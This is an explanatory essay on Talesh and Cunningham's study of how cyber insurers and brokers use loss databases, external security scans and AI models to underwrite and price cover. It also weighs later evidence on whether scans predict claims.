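# Shauhin Talesh and Bryan Cunningham on Big Data and AI in Cyber Insurance

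## The study and the market it examined

Cyber insurance covers an organisation's own losses, and its liability to others, from data breaches, cyberattacks and privacy violations. *The Technologization of Insurance*, published in the Utah Law Review in 2021, is an empirical study of how insurers and brokers use large collections of data, security scans and artificial intelligence to sell, price and manage that cover. Shauhin Talesh is a professor of law at the University of California, Irvine, and also holds appointments in sociology and criminology. His co-author, Bryan Cunningham, was then executive director of the university's Cybersecurity Research and Policy Institute and a practising cybersecurity and privacy lawyer. He had earlier been a deputy legal adviser to the White House National Security Council.

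Talesh and Cunningham use "technologization of insurance" to mean the process by which technology shapes the delivery of insurance. Their two main findings were that technology had transformed how cyber insurers judge applicants, set prices and manage risk, and that its effect on customers' security was "largely symbolic". The new tools gave the appearance of controlling risk and lent the industry legitimacy, but they changed behaviour little. In a footnote, Talesh and Cunningham add that not every insurer relies heavily on technology and that their account describes those that do.

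### Pooling and pricing risk

An insurer collects a payment, called the premium, from each of many customers and pays the covered losses of the few who suffer them, up to the policy's maximum, called the limit. Each customer trades the risk of a large loss for a small, certain cost. The insurer can offer this trade because losses across a large group are much steadier than those of any one member.

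If 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year, ten of them will have a loss on average. A premium of $10,000 per firm therefore covers the expected losses, but not the insurer's expenses and profit. The actual number of claims will typically differ from ten by about three, or 30%. With 100,000 such firms, the insurer expects 1,000 claims and a typical deviation of about 31, or 3%.

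All of this assumes that the insurer knows the chance is 1%. If the true chance is 2%, the insurer that charges $10,000 loses $10 million a year on average. Insurers estimate the chance during underwriting, when they decide whether to insure an applicant, on what terms and at what price. Car and property insurers can consult decades of loss records. Talesh and Cunningham explain that cyber insurers have only a short history to go on. Cyber insurers also face attackers who change their methods as defences improve, so old records lose value, unlike records of house fires.

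The arithmetic also holds only if one firm's loss is unrelated to another's, because adding customers does not protect an insurer when a single cause sets off many claims at once. The computer scientists Daniel Woods and Tyler Moore cite the NotPetya malware attack as an example of this risk in *Does Insurance Have a Future in Governing Cybersecurity?* (2020).

Insurers and brokers have tried to fill the gap by buying data. They buy loss databases, which record past cyber incidents and their costs, and external scans, which automatically check the parts of an organisation's systems that are visible from the internet. They also buy security scores, which are ratings that vendors calculate largely from such scans and other outside data. Brokers represent the buyer and usually earn a commission on the policies they place, often a percentage of the premium, so they tend to earn more when a client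 buys more cover.

Demand for cyber insurance grew quickly. In his 2025 book *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, Talesh cites US government figures showing written premiums of $3.1 billion in 2019, up 50% from 2016. Many insurers wanted a share, which led to what the trade calls a soft market, in which insurers compete hard for customers, so prices are low and conditions loose. In a hard market, insurers compete less, prices are higher and conditions are stricter.

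### Insurers as regulators

Economists have traditionally expected insurance to make people less careful, a problem they call moral hazard. A firm that will not bear the full cost of a breach has less reason to spend money preventing one. In 2012 the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* that insurance can have the opposite effect, and that private insurers can sometimes regulate risky conduct better than the state.

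They argue first that insurers are better informed than government inspectors or courts. Inspectors see a small sample of the conduct they regulate and earn nothing extra for setting a good standard, while courts learn only what the parties bring them. An insurer has to collect data on losses to price its policies, and the same data help to show which precautions work. It also has a motive to use them, because once the customer has paid the premium, each covered loss prevented saves the insurer money. Competition strengthens that motive, since an insurer that finds a cheap precaution can require it, cut the premium by more than the precaution costs, and win customers from its rivals.

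A condensed version of the article, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, gives examples from older kinds of insurance. Car insurers often take 20% off the premium for drivers who fit Lojack, an anti-theft transmitter. Insurers that cover workplace injuries coach employers on how to lay out a site and train staff, and the motor insurance industry pays for an institute that crash-tests new cars. Ben-Shahar and Logue think that prices have an advantage over rules here because a discount lets each firm, which knows its own costs, decide whether a device is worth installing, while a rule makes every factory install it regardless. They conclude that in many situations, though not all, insurers should regulate risk better than public regulators and courts.

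The idea appealed to officials in the United States, which has no single federal law on the collection and use of personal data. Talesh describes working sessions that the US Department of Homeland Security held with the insurance industry in 2012. The department concluded that a strong insurance market could reduce successful attacks if insurers offered more cover to firms that took preventive measures and based premiums on how well a firm protected itself. More recently, the Washington think tank FDD (2025) made a similar argument to lawmakers, saying that insurers pressure policyholders by linking discounts to responsible security choices.

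Cyber insurance is a hard test for this argument because the argument relies on insurers' superior knowledge of risk, which cyber insurers lack. Property insurers have evidence that fire doors reduce losses, but Woods and Moore observe that vendors of security products have been unable to show that their products do the same. Cyber insurers therefore cannot easily decide which precautions deserve a discount or how large it should be.

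Two other law professors, Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz, have doubts that go well beyond cyber insurance. Most of what insurers do about risk, they argue, only offsets the carelessness that the cover itself encourages, and they call this damage control rather than regulation. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, collects the examples that sceptics cite, among them insurers that underpriced risk to gain market share and insurers that encouraged box-ticking. Trout also puts the disagreement in a form that evidence could settle. Cover weakens a customer's incentive to take care by some amount, and the insurer's prices, monitoring and conditions push back by some amount. Insurance reduces harm only where the push back is the larger of the two. Nobody disputes that this sometimes happens, so the live question is how often and under what conditions. (Trout works for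 a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the answer.)

Woods and Moore had already looked for the effect in cyber insurance. They interviewed nine underwriters in the Lloyd's of London market and combined the results with earlier studies to check the claims that insurers assess security, reward it with discounts, write security duties into contracts, supply help after an attack, and build knowledge of the risk. Help after an attack was the clear success. Insurers did assess security, but often crudely. One of the earlier studies found that 45% of the pricing formulas on file with US regulators took no account of security.

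Woods and Moore's explanation for the weakness of discounts would hold even if insurers had perfect data. Most security controls cost far more than the premium they save. The policy also covers only part of what a breach costs, so the customer gains more from a good control than the insurer does. A rational customer will already have bought any control that pays for itself, so a discount can change only marginal decisions. Woods and Moore also give a counter-argument. One firm's security protects others, so an insurer that covers many of them could profit by paying for that shared benefit. None of their nine underwriters mentioned this. Woods and Moore judged cyber insurance "a weak form of governance at present".

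### How Talesh and Cunningham gathered their evidence

Talesh and Cunningham interviewed 60 people in and around the industry: underwriters, brokers, actuaries, lawyers, forensic investigators, data sellers, security vendors, data scientists, database engineers, and the risk managers who buy insurance for their companies. They recorded, transcribed and coded the interviews, which lasted 60 to 90 minutes each. They promised not to identify anyone, which matters because the industry guards its methods and a broker is unlikely to explain on the record how a chart helps sell a bigger policy. The anonymity also means that outsiders cannot go back to the speakers and check what they said.

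Talesh and Cunningham did not draw a random sample, and their 60 interviews covered ten occupations, or about six each. That is enough to learn what practices exist and how insiders explain them, but not to establish what share of insurers follow a given practice. Any percentage an interviewee gives is one person's estimate.

Over four years, Talesh and Cunningham also attended eight national conferences where people who draft, market, buy and sell cyber insurance meet. Conferences are good evidence of what the industry promises but weaker evidence of what it delivers. Thirty application forms gave them a more concrete record, showing exactly what insurers asked but not how much weight underwriters gave to the answers.

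The study's rarest evidence came from a loss database sold by one of the three or four major data providers that cyber insurers rely on. Talesh and Cunningham bought access after agreeing not to name the provider. The database held more than 90,000 records of cyber events from public sources, which users can sort by industry and company revenue. A broker enters a client's details and sees what breaches have cost similar companies. The authors simulated this process 300 times, in sectors that included agriculture, manufacturing, finance and health care, and concluded that the display tends to nudge buyers towards higher coverage limits.

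This part of the study is unusually direct because it does not depend on anyone's memory or candour. But the database is unnamed, so nobody can repeat the exercise, and competing products may present their figures differently. The simulations also do not show what real buyers did after seeing such a chart.

There is a larger gap in the evidence for the second finding, that insurance had a weak effect on security. Talesh and Cunningham did not measure how often customers suffered breaches before and after they bought insurance, or compare them with similar firms that bought none. They infer the weak effect from how insurers and customers behaved. Insurers rarely demanded improvements or gave meaningful discounts, and few customers used the pre-breach services that insurers offered (training, software, planning and advice to prevent or detect attacks). If this is right, it is hard to see how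 the insurance could have made customers much safer. The inference is sensible, but it doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and it could miss an influence that the interviewees had not noticed.

Talesh and Cunningham did not inspect any insurer's algorithm. Their account of AI comes from people who build, sell or use it. They use the term to cover "a broad array of computational techniques for predicting future outcomes" from past data, and treat the differences between deep learning, machine learning and other learning algorithms as irrelevant to their analysis. That definition includes a neural network that processes news about a company and, it seems, a fairly simple statistical formula that calculates a price from past claims. All the interviews took place before the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

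The study also uses "big data" loosely. Talesh and Cunningham define it as large, unstructured sets of data from many sources, too complex for traditional processing. Their own database is small and orderly by that standard, with about 90,000 records already sorted into peer groups. The study contains considerably more evidence about databases and scans than about AI.

### The 2025 book

Talesh returned to the subject at greater length in *Insuring Cyberinsecurity*, which uses material from 2016 to 2022. It draws on 70 interviews and 60 coded application forms, more of each than the earlier study. He also examined 26 insurance policies, more than 30 risk management services, and webinars in which brokers, lawyers and consultants promote cyber insurance.

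The book also supplies a theory that the article only hints at. It builds on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's work on American employers and civil rights law. Edelman argued that employers respond to vague laws by adopting policies and procedures, and that courts come to accept these as evidence of compliance without asking whether they work. Talesh calls cyber insurers "symbolic regulators" because he sees a similar process in their industry. In his account, insurers offer scans, tools and advice that reassure customers and the public, and legislators and regulators then defer to the industry without evidence that any of it improves security.

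The book extends the article, though, so it isn't independent evidence for the article's findings. Talesh reports the same 300 simulations on a database of the same size and repeats many of the interview passages. He also gives dates that the article leaves out. The application forms run from 2011 to 2019, and many of the interviews he quotes on technology took place between June and August 2019 or in March 2020. So although the research continued until 2022, much of the testimony about databases and scans describes insurers competing for customers in the soft market of 2019 and early 2020.

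## Loss databases and how brokers use them

Staff at data providers build loss databases from cyber incidents they find in lawsuits, news stories and companies' own disclosures. For each incident, they enter the company's name, industry and size, how the breach happened, how many records it exposed and what it cost. Some providers also collect private information from insurers and brokers, but the database that Talesh and Cunningham bought used public sources.

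A broker selects the client's peer group by industry and revenue, then enters the coverage limit the client has in mind. This produces a bar chart in which each bar represents one past incident. One line marks the client's limit, and another marks the median limit peers have bought. The trade calls this benchmarking. One broker told Talesh that his firm buys data from companies such as Advisen and NetDiligence and adds its own records, so it can tell a retailer or hospital about 35 or 40 similar clients.

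Industry and revenue are crude ways to group companies. Another broker gave Talesh the example of two health systems with the same revenue and number of patient records. One might use a standard records system from a large supplier while the other runs a custom system in-house, and only one might let patients log in from their phones. Their risks could differ widely, but they would be in the same peer group. A user who clicks on a bar can see the type of breach and the number of records exposed, but almost nothing about the company's security at the time.

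Insurers use the same databases to set prices, and small insurers rely on them most. An executive at a large insurer told Talesh and Cunningham that bought data helps more if a company lacks "as substantial a book of business", meaning a large stock of policies. If 2% of customers make a claim each year, an insurer with 50,000 customers sees 1,000 claims, enough to compare law firms with manufacturers. An insurer with 500 customers sees ten, and most groups have no claims once it divides them by industry and size. It has to use outside data, but large insurers tend to keep their own records private.

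### What the record misses

Guo, Zhang and Quan (2025) explain in *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment Using Insurtech-Empowered Risk Factors* that an incident enters a database only if the victim detects it, someone reports it, and the provider records it. The average data breach takes more than 200 days to detect, according to an IBM survey they cite.

Most of the gaps Talesh and Cunningham found arise at the reporting stage. Companies with no duty to disclose an incident usually keep it quiet. One interviewee, who worked for an insurer that also handles data, said that lawyers direct most breach responses so that legal privilege protects the details, and that victims are reluctant to share them even with the FBI. Insurers also withhold their claims data because they fear helping competitors. A peer group with few recorded incidents may therefore have had few, or may have disclosed only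 some of them.

Listed companies and regulated industries have to disclose more, so they are overrepresented in the databases, and their breaches tend to be expensive. An insurer and a forensic consultant both told Talesh and Cunningham that the databases' figures were well above the costs they saw in their own work. The insurer's and consultant's cases are also a selected sample, but it is plausible that the databases overstate costs.

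The record also covers only past losses. One former broker called benchmarking useless, comparing it to steering by the rear-view mirror while watching other drivers who are just as blind. Another broker thought it was fine if used sparingly. Later figures support the first broker's concern. The Cyentia Institute's *2025 Information Risk Insights Study* (2025) examined public records from 2008 to 2024 and found that the median loss had risen 15-fold, to almost $3 million. Ransomware costs had risen sharply, while the biggest system intrusions cost far less than they once did. A chart that pools old and new incidents can therefore understate the cost of ransomware and overstate the cost of large intrusions. Recent years can also seem safer than they were because many of their incidents have not yet been reported, as *Modeling reporting delays in cyber incidents* (2023) points out.

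### One chart in detail

Talesh and Cunningham print one chart from their 300 simulations, and Talesh reprints it in his book with more of its labels. The peer group is construction companies with revenue of $100 million to just under $250 million. The client's proposed limit is $1 million, the median peer limit is $2 million, and 92% of the losses on the chart fall within the client's proposed limit.

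Two losses exceed the $1 million limit, one of $1,550,574 and one of $18,600,000. Their mean is $10,075,287, which is $9,075,287 above the limit. That difference appears beside the chart as the "average loss amount in excess". Without the larger loss, it would be $550,574. Including the larger loss therefore makes the average excess about 16.5 times as large, though the article puts the ratio at about 15.

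The $9 million average covers only the losses that exceeded the limit and leaves out incidents that the policy would have paid in full. It is therefore not the expected loss from a breach or the typical shortfall after one, though a buyer could easily read it as either. If the remaining 8% is two losses, the chart shows about 25 in total. Spreading the shortfall over all 25 gives a very different figure, as the last column below shows.

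| Limit and data | Losses above the limit | Average excess, as the database calculates it | Average shortfall across all recorded losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million, all losses | 2 | $9,075,287 | about $726,000 |
| $1 million, without the largest loss | 1 | $550,574 | about $23,000 |
| $2 million, all losses | 1 | $16,600,000 | about $664,000 |

The bottom row shows that the database's average excess can rise even when a client is better protected. When a client doubles its limit to match its peers, the average rises from $9.1 million to $16.6 million because the smaller loss is no longer included. A buyer who responds by raising the limit again could see the average rise further.

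It would be more useful to ask how much the second million of cover would pay. Across the 25 incidents, it would have paid $550,574 towards the smaller loss and $1 million towards the larger, or about $62,000 per incident. If the company expects one such incident every 20 years, the extra cover is worth about $3,100 a year on average, which the buyer can compare with the extra premium. The 20-year figure is an assumption, because the chart includes only companies that had an incident and can't be used to estimate how likely one is.

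### Does the chart oversell insurance?

Talesh and Cunningham argue that the display nudges buyers towards higher limits. They say most of their simulations followed this pattern but don't give a count. The interviews leave little doubt that brokers use the display this way. One interviewee described a broker answering a client's "prove it" with a chart to "sort of nudge the client" towards the recommended limit. A data seller said the figures help get smaller companies "over the starting line" to buy a policy at all. No broker in the study mentioned using the data to persuade a client to buy less, which brokers who earn commission have an obvious reason to avoid.

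The argument's weak point is its proposal to remove outliers from the chart. A construction company of this size can probably survive an uninsured loss of $550,574. It buys insurance for losses like the $18.6 million one, which accounts for 97% of the money above the limit. Removing that incident would hide the main reason to buy a larger policy. Talesh and Cunningham concede that keeping outliers is "not necessarily incorrect methodologically" and that insurance exists to cover unforeseen losses, but they object that the chart can mislead a buyer who does not get a clear explanation.

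Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning that a few enormous losses make up much of the total, so outliers are especially hard to dismiss. *Cyber Risk Taxonomies* (2024) reports that "security incidents" in the Advisen database from 2008 to 2021 had a median loss of $0.20 million and a mean loss of $20.28 million, about 100 times the median.

Statisticians measure how heavy the tail of a loss distribution is with a tail index, α. For large losses, the chance of exceeding an amount x falls roughly in proportion to x^(−α), so a smaller α means a heavier tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 for cyber losses. At 0.65, a loss ten times as large is only about 4.5 times as rare. The bigger losses then add more to the total than the smaller ones do, and when α is 1 or less, the theoretical average is infinite. No real company can lose an infinite amount,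 but an average from 25 incidents is still close to meaningless, because it depends almost entirely on whether they include a giant loss. Deleting that loss as an outlier makes the average too low.

Some of the information on the screen is rather reassuring, such as the statement that a $1 million limit would have covered 92% of losses. Talesh also criticises the provider for filling in simulated costs where the real ones are unknown, without telling users how it generates them. The extra bars this adds make incidents look more common. But in the example he prints, the simulated costs also make the client's $5 million limit look safer. With actual losses only, the limit covers 92% of incidents and the average excess is $5 million. With simulated losses added, it covers 99% and the average excess falls to about $3.2 million.

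Benchmarking can leave a company with too little cover. An underwriter told Talesh that Anthem, Target and Home Depot had each bought $100 million of cyber insurance because the others had, and that each then lost $200 million to $300 million. The median peer limit has the same flaw because it is based on what other companies bought, perhaps after looking at a similar chart, rather than what they needed.

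The evidence therefore supports a narrower charge than Talesh and Cunningham's claim that the industry often manipulates big data. The database presents a misleading average, and brokers use the charts to persuade buyers to take larger policies. But nothing in the study shows that brokers intend to deceive, or that the provider designed the chart to inflate losses. A designer with no intent to mislead would also plot every incident. And because the study did not track what buyers chose after seeing a chart, it can't establish that they bought too much insurance.

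### The record in 2025 and 2026

Insurers now know much more about ordinary claims. NetDiligence's *Annual Cyber Claims Study 2025 Report* (2025) draws on 10,402 claims from 2020 to 2024, 98% of them from companies with revenue under $2 billion. Among these smaller companies, 66 of 8,936 claims (0.7%) reached $5 million, compared with 56 of 235 (24%) among large companies. The construction companies in the chart belong to the smaller group, and one of their roughly 25 recorded losses (about 4%) passed $5 million. One incident is weak evidence, but the gap between 4% and 0.7% is consistent with the complaint that public records make breaches look more expensive than they are.

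Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, go further and state that insurers have enough data to price ordinary, one-off losses by industry and company size. But claims files record what the insurer paid. This obscures costs below the deductible (the part the customer pays first) and costs above the limit, which a buyer most needs to know about when choosing a limit.

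AI has made incidents easier to record. Guo and colleagues used a language model to extract more than 11,000 incidents from a website's archive of some 35,000 articles. They also addressed the crude peer groups by adding more than 500 facts about individual companies, including customer reviews. This improved their estimates of which kinds of incident a company would suffer, but the number of incidents remained difficult to predict. A language model can't extract breaches that nobody disclosed, and Guo and colleagues expect the shortage of data to persist.

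The Cyentia Institute's count of publicly recorded incidents rose from about 450 a quarter in 2008 to about 3,000 in 2024, but the public record still seems to be a small and skewed sample. Sangari, Dallal and Whitman (2022) estimated how much goes unreported in *Modeling Under-Reporting in Cyber Incidents*. Ali and Hicks (2026), in *On The Effectiveness of the UK NIS Regulations*, cite their result as about 3% of incidents becoming public, with a bias by revenue, industry and type of incident.

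Compulsory reporting has not yet filled the gap. Ali and Hicks used freedom of information requests to find that operators of essential and digital services in the UK had reported 30 cyber incidents under the regulations in 2024. The country's National Cyber Security Centre counted 89 significant incidents in its reporting year. The two counts cover different months and not quite the same organisations, but the difference is large. Even where reports existed, some authorities held no information on how the attackers got in, or refused to release it. In the United States, a 2022 law requires critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents and ransom payments to the government (P'ng, 2025). The responsible agency reopened the reporting requirements for comment in February 2026, according to a legal alert that Ali and Hicks cite.

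Data are still scarcest on catastrophes that hit many companies at once. Henderson and colleagues had a list of only 24 in 30 years, six of them in the last decade. They therefore used a language model to search insurance claims for smaller events with several victims, found more than 150, and extrapolated from those. They estimate that an event 100 times the size of the 2023 attack on users of the MOVEit file-transfer software would occur about once in 206 years. When they repeated the calculation on resampled data, the standard deviation of that estimate was 621 years.

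## Applications, security scans and AI in underwriting

Loss databases describe other companies' past incidents. Insurers have traditionally assessed individual applicants with a form that asks about their data, security measures and past losses. Many of the people Talesh and Cunningham interviewed distrusted these forms. One security vendor said that a company's finance chief and its security staff would give very different answers, and that underwriters often get no chance to ask follow-up questions.

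A chief information security officer described correcting his company's insurance application, which had about 40 questions, such as whether the company had a written security plan. The year before, a colleague who didn't know the answers had put yes because that seemed to be what the insurer wanted. The officer changed the answers to no and warned his finance chief that the premium would probably rise. The insurer renewed the policy at a lower premium and never asked why the answers had changed.

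Insurers rarely verify what smaller companies write on the application form until there is a claim. If they then find a false answer, they can refuse to pay. A company that carelessly answers yes to a question may therefore lose its cover, even if the answer made no difference to the price.

The forms also asked for little that an insurer could check. Talesh coded 60 of them, dating from 2011 to 2019, and judged that two-thirds asked no probing questions about security practices. Most asked whether the applicant had a privacy and security policy, but only two asked for proof and only one left room for comments. Most asked whether the company encrypted its files, but only half asked about particular uses, such as data sent over public networks or stored on mobile devices. Most asked whether the company had an incident response plan, while 17 asked how long its systems would take to resume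 work after a breach or outage. The payment card industry's security standard was mentioned in 38 forms and the standards of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology in five, and no form asked about internet-connected devices.

Application forms have probably improved since 2019. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that cyber insurers now broadly agree on minimum controls such as multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. But better questions only help if the person filling in the form can answer them. Guo and colleagues give the example of a question about annual IT security spending. Many companies approve a single IT budget, so the person filling in the form can't separate out the security spending.

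### How a scan produces a score

An external scan starts with the applicant's web address and doesn't require anyone at the company to answer questions. The scanner uses the address to work out which other internet-facing systems belong to the company. If it mistakenly attributes another firm's server to the applicant, it will also attribute that server's weaknesses to the applicant.

Vendors can find the systems more easily under the older internet addressing scheme, IPv4, which has about 4.3 billion addresses. They can scan all of them in about 45 minutes, according to *Scanning the Horizon*, a 2024 study by Gallagher Re, a broker that arranges insurance for insurers. A full scan of the newer scheme, IPv6, would take at least 300,000 years, so vendors have to look for the addresses that are in use, for example by consulting the directories that link website names to addresses.

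The scanner then checks each system for weaknesses. It may find software that lacks a security update (a patch) or an open port, a numbered channel through which a computer accepts connections. Some open ports are harmless, but others let people control a machine remotely, which attracts ransomware gangs. The scanner may also check whether web certificates are valid and whether email settings make it hard for outsiders to forge messages from the company.

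Vendors add information from the dark web, the encrypted part of the internet that ordinary search engines don't index. A company's passwords may be circulating there even if its servers appear secure. Vendors then weight all the findings and combine them into a score.

A few vendors also have data from behind company firewalls. One told Talesh and Cunningham that it had exclusive rights to such data from a large security company, but received only averages for groups of companies in the same region, industry and revenue band. An underwriter could not tell from these averages whether a particular applicant was typical of its group.

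### How AI turns the data into a price

One vendor in the study used machine learning to sort through scan results, dark-web data and signs of employee sentiment. It then built one model of how often companies suffer losses and another of how large those losses are. An underwriter could enter a proposed policy and see the probable cost.

Gallagher Re uses gradient boosting, a common method, for the first model. The program receives records of many companies, some of which later made claims. It builds a small decision tree that splits the companies by features such as revenue or slow patching, then a second tree that corrects the first tree's errors, and so on. Together, the trees estimate each new applicant's chance of making a claim.

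The expected annual payout on a policy, ignoring any deductible, is λ × E[min(X, L)], where λ is the expected number of incidents a year, X is the cost of one incident, L is the policy's limit and E means the average. Suppose a company has a 3% chance of an incident each year, and the incident costs $100,000 in 70% of cases, $500,000 in 25% and $5 million in 5%. A policy with a $1 million limit would pay an average of $245,000 per incident, or $7,350 a year. Another $4 million of cover would add $6,000 a year, all of it from the $5 million incidents. If poor security scan results raise the estimated chance of an incident to 6%, both expected annual payouts double.

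The arithmetic is simple, but the inputs are hard to estimate. The cost model needs examples of rare, expensive incidents, and loss databases are least reliable for those.

Vendors also use models to find risks that many customers share. An underwriter gave the example of an insurer with 30,000 customers, 5,000 of which use the same cloud provider without the insurer knowing. Each customer might look safe on its own, but one failure at the provider could produce thousands of claims.

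### Small firms get a scan, large firms get a meeting

Insurers usually assess companies with revenue below about $250 million using little more than an application form and a security scan. One underwriter said that these companies almost never have an hour-long call, and that successful insurers ask them for as little information as possible. For some small businesses, software can price and issue a policy almost instantly. Coalition and At-Bay, two insurers that do their own scanning, could produce a quote in three to five minutes, and a human underwriter stepped in if the scan raised a warning.

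Large companies get scans too, but they can discuss the results. They meet underwriters, explain their defences and negotiate terms, and some invite several insurers to compete for their business. Talesh and Cunningham found this unequal treatment troubling. The reason for it is commercial, since an hour of an underwriter's time costs the same whether the premium is $5,000 or $500,000, and many small firms want to buy quickly. But it harms small firms when a scan is wrong, because they have little chance to correct it.

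Gallagher Re's *Can scanning technologies predict claims?* (2023) recommends much the same division. It suggests insurers might turn down small and medium-sized companies over bad port findings, but use the same findings to guide conversations with large ones.

### What scans miss

Several of Talesh and Cunningham's interviewees thought the scans were poor. An underwriter said that scanning the exterior reveals something about the web server but little about what is happening inside the network. A forensic consultant complained of many false positives, in which the scans flagged companies that were fairly secure. He added that many clients keep their most important data with outside suppliers, which have suppliers of their own, and that the scans covered none of them.

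Scans can also make good security look bad. Some companies set up decoys, called honeypots, that look vulnerable so that defenders can watch attackers. The head of one insurer's cyber division said these can lower a company's grade for open ports. A scan done when the policy is sold soon goes out of date, but most vendors in the study did not repeat their scans during the policy.

These are good reasons not to treat a score as a full security audit, but they don't show that scores are useless for insurance. A scan that misses most of a company's network can still predict claims if companies that neglect their visible systems also neglect the rest, or if attackers pick targets by scanning for the same weaknesses. Talesh and Cunningham reported that none of their interviewees gave them data showing that scans predict losses. One underwriter called the idea a theory that nobody had proved or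 disproved.

The complaint about suppliers is also less true now. By 2024, Bitsight, one of the largest scanning vendors, was supplying data on which outside services each company used. In July of that year, a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million devices. Within 24 hours, Gallagher Re had used this kind of data to show its insurer clients which industries were most exposed.

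### Did underwriting depend on the scores?

Talesh and Cunningham write that, for many insurers, whether and how to cover an applicant "largely hinges" on big data, technology and AI. Yet they quote an insider who challenged them to find an underwriting guideline that tied a Bitsight score to a price or a refusal. He said insurers used the scores as a second opinion. If he was right, underwriting can't have depended much on those scores.

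But the insider had a commercial interest. The article's footnotes attribute his remarks to the same interview in which someone says "we" when describing At-Bay's scanning system. At-Bay sells itself as an alternative to insurers that buy scores from vendors, so it benefits if those insurers seem to be ignoring what they bought. Other interviewees contradicted him. A data seller said some insurers were working risk assessments into their guidelines and using them to decide how much authority an underwriter had. An underwriter said third-party data fed directly into his company's rating of customers.

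Later evidence suggests that both claims were too strong. Of 34 insurers that Gallagher Re counted in 2023, 32 used external scanning data but only 23 used it in underwriting. Few insurers yet used it directly in pricing. A growing minority had rules based on individual findings, such as refusing an applicant with an exposed remote-access port or reducing part of its cover. Scans seem to have affected who got insurance, and on what terms, more than its price. The 34 insurers aren't a random sample, and the count came three years after most of the interviews, so it can't prove what insurers did in 2020.

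### Do scans predict claims?

In a 2023 study, Gallagher Re tested the theory that Talesh and Cunningham's underwriter had called unproven. It matched policies sold over 18 months with Bitsight's data from when each policy began, then checked which companies later made claims. The researchers trained their model on 70% of the data and tested it on the other 30%, with no company in both parts.

Revenue and industry predicted claims better than anything in the scans. Most of the scan data added nothing once the model had the other information. The most useful scan measure was how quickly a company patched known flaws, followed by the state of its ports. Both predicted claims better when measured over a year than on a single day, which supports the objection about snapshots.

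The scans identified the riskiest fifth of companies but barely distinguished among the other four-fifths. Overall scores did worse than the best individual measures that went into them. Five vendors ranked the same companies very differently, and Gallagher Re found that they often gave weight to data with little or no value for predicting claims.

The 2024 study was larger, covering more than 62,000 companies in 67 countries and over 1,000 claims above a set size. When the model used only scan data, the fifth of companies it rated worst were 3.17 times as likely to claim as the fifth it rated best. When the model also used facts such as revenue, industry and location, the ratio rose to 6.93. The number of internet addresses a company had was the second-best predictor, after revenue.

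A ratio of 3.17 is useful to an insurer but is a weak guide to whether any one company will claim. About 1.6% of the companies in the study made a claim. If the better four-fifths all had the same risk, as the earlier study roughly suggests, about 1.1% of them claimed, against 3.6% of the worst fifth. The worst fifth would then account for 44% of all claims, yet about 96% of its members would have made none. An insurer that refused them all would turn away many companies that would not have claimed. It might still profit, since Gallagher Re estimates that dropping the worst fifth would have cut the loss ratio, the share of premiums paid out in claims, by 16.35%.

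Some of the patterns make sense as causes. Slow patching was the best scan predictor of ransomware claims, and weak protection against forged email was the best predictor of claims from hacked or impersonated email accounts. Other patterns are puzzling, such as the finding that companies with a visible email security gateway, a filter that blocks dangerous messages, sometimes had more claims. Gallagher Re suspects that visible gateways are badly configured. An insurer can use that pattern to set prices, but a company that removed its filter to get a better rating would probably be less safe.

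Both studies have commercial interests behind them. Bitsight sells the data tested in them, and Gallagher Re sells insurers tools and advice for using such data. Bitsight had no access to the claims data in the 2024 study, which limited its influence on the results, but outsiders can't repeat the analysis without that data. Gallagher Re also reported results that were awkward for scanning vendors, including the disagreement between their scores.

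The results weaken Talesh and Cunningham's doubts about whether scans measure risk at all. They don't settle whether scans are much more reliable than older methods, which Talesh and Cunningham also doubted. Gallagher Re compared scan data with revenue, industry and similar facts, but not with answers on application forms or what an underwriter learns in a meeting.

Guo and colleagues built their model from incident records and facts about individual companies, without security scans. They trained and tested it on 39,636 observations, each covering one company in one year. Because the observations came from incident records, they all seem to cover years in which the company had an incident. A model trained on such data can learn which kinds of incident a company tends to have, but not what distinguishes companies that have incidents from those that don't.

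Models trained on past claims also go out of date. Between Gallagher Re's two studies, port security became less important and mobile app security became more important. AI could speed up such changes. Trout and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic unveiled in April 2026, could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. Security scans can detect missing patches but not flaws that nobody has reported yet.

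### Who can check the results

Companies often didn't know they were being scanned. One underwriter told Talesh and Cunningham that applicants were "not aware at all". A broker said that some underwriters withheld the results because the data could be distorted and caused friction with buyers. That is a poor reason for secrecy, since applicants are well placed to spot errors in a scan, such as the inclusion of a decoy or another company's server. Withholding the results also wastes a chance to get real weaknesses fixed, though perhaps a smaller one than Talesh and Cunningham imply. Gallagher Re found in 2023 that even the best programmes for warning customers about new threats got an active response less than 25% of the time.

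Insurers have to trust vendors that lose nothing directly when a score is wrong. The insider from the At-Bay interview pointed out that Bitsight doesn't pay the claims. He also doubted that its analysts would argue with an insurer's actuaries who misused a score, because the insurer is the customer. His point about incentives is fair, even though he is a competitor, but vendors have some reason to be accurate because insurers can compare scores with their own claims and change supplier.

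State regulators may see even less. In the United States, insurance is regulated mainly by the states, and insurers often have to file their pricing methods with them. A vendor of AI models told Talesh and Cunningham that its clients still filed traditional actuarial models, while some also used the AI's outputs in their ratings. If so, the filings are an incomplete record of how insurers set prices, and the earlier finding that 45% of filed formulas ignored security may understate how much attention insurers paid to it. This is one vendor's account, though, and it had an interest in making its product sound widely used. Some cyber policies also come from "non-admitted" insurers, which a state has not licensed in the usual way and regulates more lightly.

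The same vendor said it had helped state regulators work out how to evaluate cyber risk. Talesh and Cunningham worry that regulators could judge insurers with the same flawed data the insurers use.

### Discrimination and the regulators' response

The article also discusses proxy discrimination, a concern raised by other scholars rather than a finding of the study. The law professors Anya Prince and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2020 that if a trait such as race helps to predict losses but the law keeps it out of a model, an AI system will tend to use other data as a proxy for it. A postcode can become such a proxy without anyone intending it.

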